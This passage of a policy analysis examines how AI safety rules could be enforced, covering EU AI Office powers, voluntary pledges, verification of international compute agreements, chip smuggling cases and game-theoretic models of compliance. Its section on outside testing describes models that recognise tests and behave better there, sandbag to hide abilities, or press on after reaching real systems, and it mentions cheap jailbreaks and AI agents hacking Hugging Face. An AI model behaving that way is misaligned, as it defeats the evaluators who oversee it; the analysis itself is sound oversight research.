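American encryption rules also failed because they did not bind companies in other countries. An international standard has the same weakness wherever a government does not adopt it. Parrack puts the American advantage over China in computing power at about nine to one, and Wang puts it at seven to one. If the United States and its allies adopted a standard and China did not, the signers would therefore hold at least 87% of the two sides' combined computing power.

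The remainder is still enough to build a powerful model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that in practice. If Huawei's data centre in Horinger worked on nothing else, it would pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in:

10²⁵ ÷ (81,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 310,000 seconds, or about 3.6 days.

A training run a hundred times larger, perhaps closer to what a frontier model now requires, would take about a year. A shortage of chips can therefore keep a country from leading, but not from building models that would count as dangerous under the standard. Better training methods also reduce the computing power needed for a given ability, so limiting a country to a fixed share of computing power protects less each year.

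Gaps in a standard's coverage matter more for some risks than for others. If accidents happen roughly in proportion to how much frontier AI people develop and run, a standard that covers nine-tenths of that activity could address most accidents. But an attacker can choose a model that the standard doesn't cover, so the standard helps against misuse only to the extent that uncovered models are less capable.

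Signers might also fear that a demanding standard would let the others catch up. Parrack thinks the United States can slow its research somewhat without falling behind China, because it could match China's research speed with a fraction of its own computing power and use the rest for safety and security. This depends on developers preventing theft and distillation, which they have not managed so far. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy write in *The Compute Coalition* (2026) that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure, so the advantage that would let the United States slow down may not last.

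Countries that control the chip supply can extend a standard beyond its signers by attaching conditions to sales. The November rule on remote access already does this for a national restriction. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security tells data centres and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, and threatens import restrictions or tighter chip licensing against countries that tolerate evasion. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies run. Signers of a safety standard could similarly sell chips only to data centres whose customers had passed the standard's tests. Malaysia or Brazil would find such terms hard to refuse, while China could refuse them more easily, and increasingly so as Huawei's output grows.

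## Enforceability: detecting breaches and making them costly

Conditions on chip sales, testing standards and bans on foreign users work only if someone enforces them. Enforcement requires a rule clear enough for an outsider to recognise a breach, someone to detect the breach, a body with the legal power and staff to act, and a penalty that exceeds what the violator gained.

Suppose a company stands to gain G from a breach. Let p be the chance that anyone detects it, q the chance that a regulator then imposes a penalty, and F the size of the penalty. A company that cares only about money will comply when

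p × q × F > G.

If a company would gain $100 million by skipping a test, the fine is $500 million, and the chance of detection and the chance that a detected breach is fined are both one in two, the expected penalty is $125 million and the company runs the test. If the chance of detection falls to one in ten, the expected penalty falls to $25 million, and only a fine above $2 billion would deter the company. A vague rule lowers both chances, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to do what is "appropriate". A large fine may therefore deter nobody if it is unlikely to be imposed, although companies also care about their reputations and executives care about avoiding prison.

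### The EU's new powers

The EU's AI Act provides for all four steps. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, through its AI Office, has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, access their models to evaluate them, and require providers to reduce risks. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission says it can also have a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

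A fine of three per cent of a year's turnover is about 11 days' turnover. Christoph (2026) calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that this would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The additional profit from skipping a required evaluation to launch a month early could conceivably exceed the fine. Losing the whole European market is a greater threat, but it is effective mainly against providers of hosted models.

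The AI Office used its mildest power, the formal request for information, within weeks. It sent the first requests on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models that pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received one, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act*, a Spanish blog post (TIC's en la Web, 2026). Some requests concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others copyright and transparency. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their models under control, and mentioned recall as an option in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

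The first fine is probably some way off. The Commission calls technical discussions with providers its first tool of choice, and its procedure for fines was still a draft in October. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft gives the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years, so a developer could replace its model many times before a case ended.

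Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but platforms started to take compliance more seriously. Early investigations under the AI Act could have the same effect on AI developers.

The EU is weaker at detecting breaches. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The AI Office now has a complaint tool for the public, a confidential tool for whistleblowers and a channel for companies that build on other developers' models. Staff still have to follow up the reports, and Christoph describes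 the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, citing a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

California's penalties are far smaller. A large developer that violates its own published safety framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year. It is also legally unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). But the state has other options, and according to Johnson, it has also sued OpenAI over its agents' hacking in the summer.

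### Whether companies keep voluntary promises

Most of the declarations that companies signed in 2026 carry no penalty, so their effect depends largely on whether the signers keep their word. The best evidence on this comes from eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

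The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%. On protecting model weights, 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company with excellent but secret security would also get one. Some of the 11 also barely develop models. The scores can also be too generous. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they don't produce any.

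The scores therefore measure disclosure better than conduct. Two researchers separately judged each of the 480 combinations of company and question, and they disagreed on almost a quarter of them, largely because the promises were vaguely worded. If two careful readers can't agree whether a company has kept a promise, a regulator would struggle to prove that the company broke it.

The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit have the same problem. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. The study assessed what companies wrote, not what they did, so a careful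 company with a short document would score badly. A framework that combined the best practice from each of the 12 would have scored 54%, so clearer promises are evidently possible.

A company can also rewrite a promise before keeping it becomes inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. Some now make pausing conditional on what competitors do. Seven experts graded nine companies for the index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic ranked first with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

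The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and the grades depend on how each expert weighed the evidence. The finding about pauses is stronger because anyone can compare the old and new texts. It also shows a weakness that no scoring system can fix, which is that a company breaks no rule if it withdraws a voluntary pledge before acting against it.

### Inspecting another country's AI

If the United States and China agreed to test their most capable models before release, neither would rely on the other's word. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to check that each country had described its declared work accurately, and look for undeclared work at both known and hidden data centres.

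Several verification methods already exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024) conclude in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections of data centres can often replace them.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Large data centres and their likely power use | In use |
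| Spying | Hidden sites and false declarations | In use, but hard for others to check |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Undeclared training or faked tests | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| Physical inspection | The number and type of chips on a site | Feasible if the host allows it |
| Security features in chips | Logs of what the chips ran | Some features are common, but using them against a hostile state is unproven |
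| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic matches the declared work | Proposed |
| Power sensors and repeated calculations | Whether training records are genuine and complete | Proposed |

In outline, the last method would have a developer save copies of the model at regular intervals during training, along with the data used between them. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, repeat the calculations on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals and inspectors checked 50, they would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one false interval. This assumes that a false interval always fails the check, but AI chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, and a dishonest developer could design data to pass it. Baker and colleagues list tests for such data among the unsolved problems.

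Inspectors would also need to know that the developer had shown them everything. They could estimate a site's total computing from its power use and subtract the declared work. But small errors matter here. A data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, performs about

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations.

A 10% error in the estimate could hide a training run three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Estimates from satellite images are much less precise. The top of Epoch AI's range for the computing power at Huawei's Horinger site was about four times the bottom.

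These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months. They would not catch a small group running a stolen model. Inspections could also expose the secrets that each side most wants to protect, so inspectors would need ways to check a model or its code without taking copies.

Even a proven breach might have few consequences, because no court can fine China or the United States. The other side could respond by leaving the agreement, restricting trade or stopping chip sales. It could at least treat a refusal to admit inspectors as a sign of a breach, as states do in nuclear non-proliferation. With today's methods, the two governments could probably check compliance with a modest agreement to declare large data centres and let inspectors count the chips, but they could not yet be confident about what those chips were doing.

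### Checking who is using a model

A ban on foreign users requires a provider to know its customers' nationality. The easiest evidence to get is about location, namely the internet address a request comes from and the country where the customer's payment card was issued. A user abroad can get around both checks with a virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through a computer in another country, and an account bought from a reseller.

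A user's location also doesn't show their nationality, since a Canadian engineer in Seattle is a foreign national and an American student in Toronto is not. To establish nationality, the provider would have to ask for a passport or similar document and compare it with a live photograph of the user. Many Americans have no passport, and an ordinary driving licence doesn't prove citizenship. If the rule exempted permanent residents, as the deemed-export rule does, the provider would have to check their immigration papers too. Even then, someone could pass the check and hand the account to a friend, or a foreign intelligence service could recruit an American to open one.

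Business customers are harder still, because a provider may see only one company account used by thousands of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains that a company may have to control every internal tool, automated agent or sales platform that passes requests to a restricted model. A foreign contractor might use the model through such a tool without knowing it. The provider would depend on its customers to check their own staff, and would be unlikely to discover if a customer hadn't.

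A total shutdown is much easier to enforce than a ban that applies only to foreigners. After 12 June, an official could check Anthropic's compliance by trying to open Fable 5. A ban on foreigners alone would have spared American users, but officials would have had to audit the identity checks run by Anthropic and its customers.

### How chips reach China through other countries

Chips are physical objects, so they should be easier to trace than users. Smugglers usually start with a buyer in a country where the sale is legal. The buyer orders servers for what it says is its own data centre, then sends them on to China or sells them to another company that does. Each additional company makes it harder for the manufacturer to learn who will use the chips.

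The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud-computing company, shows how slow such investigations can be. According to the US Department of Justice's *JOINT STATEMENT FROM DEPARTMENT OF COMMERCE AND DEPARTMENT OF JUSTICE* (2026), Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected the company together. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

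Prosecutors announced the first charges related to Megaspeed on 8 December 2026, at least 23 months after the inquiry began. The US Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges a conspiracy to divert servers to China, partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. The indictment adds a Chinese electronics executive to a March case involving about $2.5 billion of servers. *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme* (Farrell, 2026) reports prosecutors' allegation that a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro Computer had a broker buy more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese front company and ship them to Megaspeed. The co-founder pleaded not guilty to the original charges in April, and the broker signed a plea agreement in September.

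The indictment quotes April 2025 messages about this business. If the allegations are true, the scheme was still operating then, after Commerce had opened its inquiry but before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off.

Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. Commerce can also impose a civil penalty of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A penalty of twice the value would deter smugglers making a profit of 50% of a shipment's value if they thought the chance of paying it was above one in four. But a front company with no assets won't pay, so the threat of prison probably matters more.

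The Justice and Commerce departments say that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the present administration, and that Commerce has raised its financial penalties eighteenfold from the previous administration's level. Both departments want to look tough, and their figures don't include smugglers who weren't caught. In recent years, the Bureau of Industry and Security has had only a few hundred staff to cover all the products it controls, and about a dozen officers posted abroad.

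Enforcing American export controls also requires help from other governments. Something that breaks American export law may be legal in the country where it happens, and American agents can't search an office there on their own authority. Singapore's police found no offence by Megaspeed's head but barred her from returning to the country, and investigations continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). American prosecutors have not charged her.

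It is also unclear whether political pressure affected the case. House Democrats have asked Commerce whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether officials halted the inquiry, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In their statement, the departments allege no wrongdoing by Nvidia or Commerce officials. On 20 November President Trump promised "tremendous penalties" for companies that put data centres in other countries, but gave no details and said he had not briefed his officials. Until those penalties are defined, companies can't weigh them against expected profits.

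### What outside testers can see

Enforcing a requirement for strong safeguards means testing them. Developers run their own tests and also hire private firms or invite government institutes to run others. Once a model is public, anyone with an account can look for a jailbreak, and FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5 showed how cheaply they can find one.

Testers need more than an ordinary account to find out which abilities a model's safeguards hide. With an account, they see only the answers and may not know whether the model or a separate classifier refused a request. A helpful-only version shows what the model can do when it isn't trained to refuse, and the model's written reasoning may explain an odd result. With the weights, testers can examine the model's internal activity or retrain it to bring out abilities it hasn't shown. Developers have good reasons to limit such access, since it also exposes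 what competitors and thieves want.

The EU's AI Office can demand access, including to source code, through an API or other technical means. Christoph notes that providers who refuse face a fine. British and American testers still depend largely on developers' consent, although Anthropic promised the US government early access as part of its June settlement.

Even full access may not be enough if the model can detect that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises nine tests in ten. Testers would then see it misbehave in only 0.2% of tests. Running more tests would make that estimate more precise but would not correct it. A model might also deliberately perform badly to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call "sandbagging", and so avoid the stricter safeguards that a higher score would trigger.

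Models can also mistake real systems for a simulation. In Anthropic's hacking exercises, models discounted the evidence that they had reached real systems and carried on. Testers can try to make tests look like ordinary work, compare how a model behaves with and without hints that it is being tested, or look in its internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. These checks make a good result more believable, but none can prove that the model would behave the same way in real use.

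### The weakest step of each response

Voluntary international standards usually lack clear rules. A company can hardly break a promise to support outside testing "where appropriate", so there is little to detect or penalize. The EU's AI Act has clearer rules and serious penalties, but a small office has to find out what happens inside companies that know far more than it does. Detection is also the weakest step in enforcing agreements between states, because the best tools for checking how a rival uses its chips don't exist yet.

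State access restrictions carry the harshest penalties, including prison, and a government can enforce them quickly against a company it can identify. They are weakest at detecting individuals who use borrowed accounts and servers shipped out of Singapore under another company's name. A total shutdown avoids most of this problem because it cuts off everyone, including users who followed the rules.

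Safeguards on public models are the easiest to check, although models that recognise tests are making this harder. No rule sets how bad a failure must be before the developer has to act. In June, there was a way to detect a breach, the power to act on it and a penalty, but nobody had defined what counted as a breach.

In theory, a higher fine can sometimes make up for a lower chance of detection. But it has no effect on a front company that disappears before paying, and it can't undo an attack that nobody noticed in time.

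## Where the responses support each other and where they conflict

A total shutdown is easy to check, but it can damage the other two responses. Shared standards depend on testers in several countries examining the same models, and safeguards depend on the engineers who know them best. The June order cut off AISI partway through its evaluation and barred Anthropic's foreign engineers.

### What the June order cost American allies

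The ban also covered security staff working for America's international partners, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out. Anthropic had offered the EU access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the EU lost it within days. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported on 16 June that no European bank had yet received the model. European banks therefore had to prepare for attacks using a kind of tool they couldn't examine. This is a problem for the United States too, because a successful attack on a large European bank would quickly affect American ones.

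An ally's access may have contributed to the order. In *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, Froman, who heads the Council on Foreign Relations, lists several explanations then in circulation, without endorsing any. One is that Anthropic had shared a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission. If that explanation is right, the dispute was partly about whether a company or its government chooses the users in a trusted-access programme.

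European politicians treated the order as a warning. The European Commission had already published a plan to reduce Europe's dependence on American technology, and the order strengthened that effort. CEPA quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, who said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty". Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, wanted Europe to reserve its data and market for European technology first. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, drew a similar lesson on his way to the G7 summit in France, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Earlier in June, his government had announced a plan to help middle powers develop an alternative to the biggest AI companies.

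Restricting access to one of the best-protected models can push users towards some of the worst-protected. Froman thinks other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and models that are a step behind, many of them Chinese and open-weight. Choosing the second would weaken safeguards as well as reduce American sales. For example, a hospital that switches from Fable 5 to a downloaded Chinese model loses the provider's monitoring and probably gets a model whose refusals are easier to bypass.

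It is much less clear how many customers have switched models. Speeches about sovereignty are easy to make, and 18 days is too short to rebuild a product around another model. A second shutdown would probably cause more switching, because customers have now had time to prepare for one.

European independence could also help safety, because the EU's AI Office could test a French frontier model without worrying that the US government might withdraw it partway through. But another frontier developer would also be another competitor under pressure to release quickly, with model weights that need protecting from theft.

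### Secrecy and shared evidence

The encryption that protects online banking and private messages relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on breaking this encryption. The agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, according to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

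The two companies and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the government that their models were progressing on this mathematics much faster than expected. VandeHei (2026) reports for Axios, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the companies had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had paused.

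Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement on 5 December that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography used on the internet, and said these posed no immediate threat. The weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and were consulting it on what to disclose and when. Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the companies are restricting access to the research, and Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they will not publish their methods. But the companies announced no pause and defended the testing, arguing that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

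The NSA then disputed the reports (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 8 December 2026), so outsiders can't be sure exactly what the agency requested.

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work in cryptography, opposes slowing the research. She argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that attempts to break cryptography make it stronger. She favours careful disclosure, but thinks nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her case against a pause is persuasive. If another country's researchers are only months behind, a pause deprives defenders of those months and gives them very little protection.

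Her argument doesn't require anyone to publish the methods now. Replacing the internet's encryption takes years, so the few weeks that researchers usually wait before describing a software flaw would be far too short. The NSA and two other American bodies took a reasonable middle course on 2 December, when they urged organisations to move to the post-quantum standards immediately but did not reveal how the weaknesses work.

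A shared standard needs more information than that. To judge whether a new model is dangerous in this respect, a Japanese testing institute would need suitable test problems and earlier models' scores for comparison. The American government could give both to a few cleared specialists abroad without revealing how to attack anything. It may already have shared this information with its closest intelligence partners, but that would not help the EU's AI Office or an ISO committee.

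The same difficulty extends beyond cryptography. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", though he approves of how the agency handled the encryption scare. The rejections were presumably based on evidence about what makes a model dangerous, and if the NSA doesn't share it, other countries will write their standards without the most useful cases.

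### A shared test as a trigger

In June the United States could stop a frontier model but had not settled who should decide, what evidence should prompt the decision or how the public would know it was justified. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) described these gaps while Fable 5 was still offline. A shared severity test could settle what evidence should prompt the decision.

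If governments had agreed to use a scale like the one Anthropic later drafted for jailbreaks, a critical rating might have allowed a temporary suspension, a middle rating might have required a repair within days, and a rating of zero would have required nothing. Other governments could then have used the same rating to decide whether to warn their own hospitals and banks.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would apply the idea to whole models. Federal agencies would define hazard levels for AI within six months and set required safeguards for each. The proposal borrows from the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and from biosafety levels, which specify the laboratory precautions a given germ requires. Biosafety levels are an encouraging precedent because laboratories in many countries use similar four-level systems, though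 no treaty requires it.

Restrictions can in turn give a developer time to repair its safeguards. Anthropic trained its new classifier while Fable 5 was offline, and the classifier then gave Commerce a reason to lift the order. But the people who defend hospitals and power stations can keep their access while a developer makes repairs. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* proposes that trusted defenders of critical infrastructure get new models first, and that any decision to block a release be limited in time and reversible where possible.

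Attaching consequences to a rating also gives people a reason to distort it. A developer will want a low score, while a competitor that reports a flaw may want a high one. Rasser describes the June shutdown as the result of a competitor's private report to a cabinet secretary, which officials then judged in private. The competitor, Amazon, was also a large investor in Anthropic, so its motives were not simply those of a rival. Still, neither the developer nor the company that reports the flaw should assign the rating.

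### The G7 talks on trusted partners

A government that controls access to something valuable can offer that access as a reward. When the G7 leaders met in Evian-les-Bains three days after the June shutdown, delegates discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use American frontier models despite the ban. Diplomats told Rose, Rinke and Payne that delegates raised the idea mainly with Commerce Secretary Lutnick, around the opening dinner. CEPA describes Lutnick himself as pitching it.

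At its summit on 17 June, the G7 proposed a trusted partnership to the heads of AI companies (Rose, 2026, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*). Amodei was due to attend the leaders' working lunch while his company's two newest models were still offline.

The talks did not quickly give foreigners access. When Commerce partly restored access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, it approved only American organisations. Four days later it lifted the order, which also ended the ban that the proposed exemption for partners would have covered. At the start of July, foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos 5, and Chatham House described the G7 scheme as still under discussion.

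The proposal could have supported a standard if it had let countries earn access by meeting published conditions, such as protecting the model from theft and sharing test results. CEPA warns that Washington would instead grant or remove access at will, with allies scrambling to get on the list. A country that can lose access for political reasons has less reason to invest in compliance than in a model of its own.

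Amodei wants a more structured version of the same bargain. Democracies would form a coalition whose members freely share chips and the machines that make them, coordinate their safety rules and deny the hardware to adversaries. Countries that are less naturally aligned could join later if they met the coalition's standards. He would steadily increase the benefits of joining and the drawbacks of staying out. American AI companies would benefit commercially from such a coalition, but a simple model can show that the strategy has a sound basis.

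### A standard between two states

Suppose two states have agreed on a safety standard, and each must decide whether to keep it or break it, perhaps by skipping tests to release models sooner. In each cell below, the first number shows how well State A does and the second how well State B does. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

| | B keeps the standard | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
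| A keeps the standard | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the standard, A gets 3 by keeping it and 4 by breaking it. If B breaks it, A gets 1 by keeping it and 2 by breaking it. A therefore does better by breaking the standard whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both break it and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

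If a state that breaks the standard alone incurs a penalty of 2, perhaps because others stop selling it chips, its payoff falls from 4 to 2.

| | B keeps the standard | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A breaks it | 2, 1 | 2, 2 |

If each side expects the other to keep the standard, both now keep it, because keeping it yields 3 and breaking it yields 2. If each expects the other to break it, both still break it, because nobody penalises a violation that everyone commits, so breaking it yields 2 and keeping it yields 1. Both outcomes are stable, so the penalty can protect an agreement that both sides already follow, but it can't get them to start following one.

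If A believes B will comply with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p* from keeping the standard and 2 from breaking it, so it should keep the standard only if *p* is above one half. With many states, *p* can stand for the share of the others that comply, so more than half must comply before the rest have reason to. The threshold is 1/*F* for a penalty *F*, so raising the penalty to 4 would lower the threshold to one quarter.

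If others notice a lone violation with probability *d*, the violator's expected payoff is 4 − 2*d*. This is less than the payoff of 3 from complying only if *d* is above one half. A threat to stop selling chips would therefore not deter a state that expected to conceal most of its violations.

A reward works differently from a penalty. Suppose there is no penalty, but an outside supplier gives 1.5 to any state that keeps the standard, whatever the other does. If the other state keeps the standard, a state then gets 4.5 for keeping it and 4 for breaking it. If the other breaks it, the payoffs are 2.5 and 2. Each state should comply even if it expects to be the only one, so a reward could get an agreement started. This supports Amodei's plan to attract members with chips, at least for countries that need to buy them. Chips would do less to secure an agreement between the United States and China,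 which both have their own suppliers.

States also deal with each other repeatedly, so the prospect of losing future cooperation can replace a formal penalty. A state that breaks the standard gains 1 in that round, but if the agreement then collapses, it gets 2 instead of 3 in every later round. In most areas of trade, that is a strong reason to comply. It is a weaker reason in AI if a government believes that a short lead could become permanent, because that government won't care much about later rounds. Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind to modern soldiers facing medieval swordsmen. Leaders who believe this will be harder to deter with any penalty they can recover from.

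### What three earlier agreements suggest

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, fits the model best. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption, had joined, so no early member had to fear complying almost alone. Members then had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them, unless the non-member showed that it met the rules anyway. In 1990 richer members agreed to help poorer ones with the cost of complying. China and India joined over the next two years, and eventually every UN member did.

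An AI standard could copy the Montreal Protocol's threshold by taking effect once its members hold, say, two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, which the United States and its allies could reach without China. Copying the trade limits would be harder because customs officers can't stop a download of model weights as they can a cylinder of refrigerant. The protocol's members had safer substitutes to sell, whereas a developer can't easily replace a model's skill at finding software flaws without making the model less useful to defenders. Cheating would also be harder to detect because an undeclared training run can't be found by sampling the air, which is how scientists discovered in 2018 that somebody was again producing a banned chemical. They later traced much of it to eastern China.

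Nuclear trade shows how a supplier can make access conditional on inspection. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members may supply nuclear material and specialised equipment to states without nuclear weapons only if international inspectors can check the material. India, which never joined, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main supplier countries responded by coordinating their export rules, and in 1992 they agreed to sell major items only to countries that accepted inspection of all their nuclear activities. They made an exception for India in 2008, mostly for strategic and commercial reasons. North Korea joined the treaty, built a weapons programme anyway and announced its withdrawal in 2003.

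Supplying nuclear technology only to countries that accept inspections can work for decades against most buyers and still fail against a determined one. A similar policy for AI would sell advanced chips only to data centres that admit inspectors. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but they can't learn what chips are computing by counting them. The nuclear bargain also mainly restricted countries without nuclear weapons. A similar bargain for AI would put inspectors in Malaysian data centres, although the most capable models are in the United States and China. Amodei prefers to regulate today's models like aircraft, but he accepts that future ones may resemble nuclear materials and need stricter rules.

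The Wassenaar Arrangement is closest to existing export controls on AI. Since 1996 its members, now 42 countries excluding China, have agreed on lists of weapons and dual-use technology to control. Each member decides for itself whether to grant a licence, and can approve a sale that another has refused. In the terms of the game, a lone violator faces no penalty. Changes to the lists need every member's consent, including Russia's. After Russia obstructed updates following its invasion of Ukraine, the United States and several partners adopted matching controls on some technologies outside the arrangement.

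Wassenaar also shows that a coordinated rule can harm defenders as a national one does, and take longer to correct. In 2013 its members added controls related to "intrusion software", meaning programs that get past a computer's defences. Security researchers objected that they might need licences to discuss flaws with colleagues abroad, but members did not add exemptions for reporting flaws and responding to attacks until 2017. Katie Moussouris, who helped the American delegation negotiate those exemptions and reviewed Amazon's report for Anthropic in June, made much the same complaint about the Fable 5 order as researchers had made about the 2013 controls.

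### One safety finding under three designs

Several proposals from 2026 would combine testing, safeguards and a power to restrict access. They are easiest to compare on a single case. Suppose a university researcher discovers a prompt that gets a popular American model to find serious new flaws in hospital software. No other public model can find them. The researcher tells the developer and the government, and nobody has yet used the technique in an attack.

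Rasser's proposed agency would have 72 hours to check the claim. It would already have reviewed the model for up to 30 days before release, so it could compare the new result with its records. He sets out four levels of response. A narrow jailbreak would require a repair and monitoring, and moderate help with misuse would lead to narrower access and closer logging. A dangerous ability behind safeguards that people can bypass would lead to temporary restrictions and controlled access. An acute threat to national security would lead to an emergency order and a classified review. The hospital case seems to belong at the third level. By Thursday the agency could limit the model's security functions to vetted users while the developer worked on a repair. The agency would then need independent validation and a written decision within 30 days, and the developer could go to court.

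It is unclear whether anyone could check such a claim in three days. Rasser would build the agency around CAISI, which he notes has completed more than 40 evaluations. That shows experience more than speed, but testing one prompt is a far smaller job than evaluating a whole model. Staffing is a bigger worry. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30 people and has received about $30 million in total since 2024, and he cites an estimate that a properly equipped centre would need about $84 million a year.

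A framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June sets out Amodei's proposed power to block a release in more detail. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Independent evaluators would examine these developers' models and publish their views. An agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

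This design would handle the hospital finding less predictably. Developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition covers stolen weights, actual harm and certain kinds of deception by a model, so a jailbreak that nobody has exploited doesn't appear to qualify. The agency could act if the developer's own risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. One option in the framework would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Another would require it to ask a court, though it could impose provisional measures if catastrophe were imminent.

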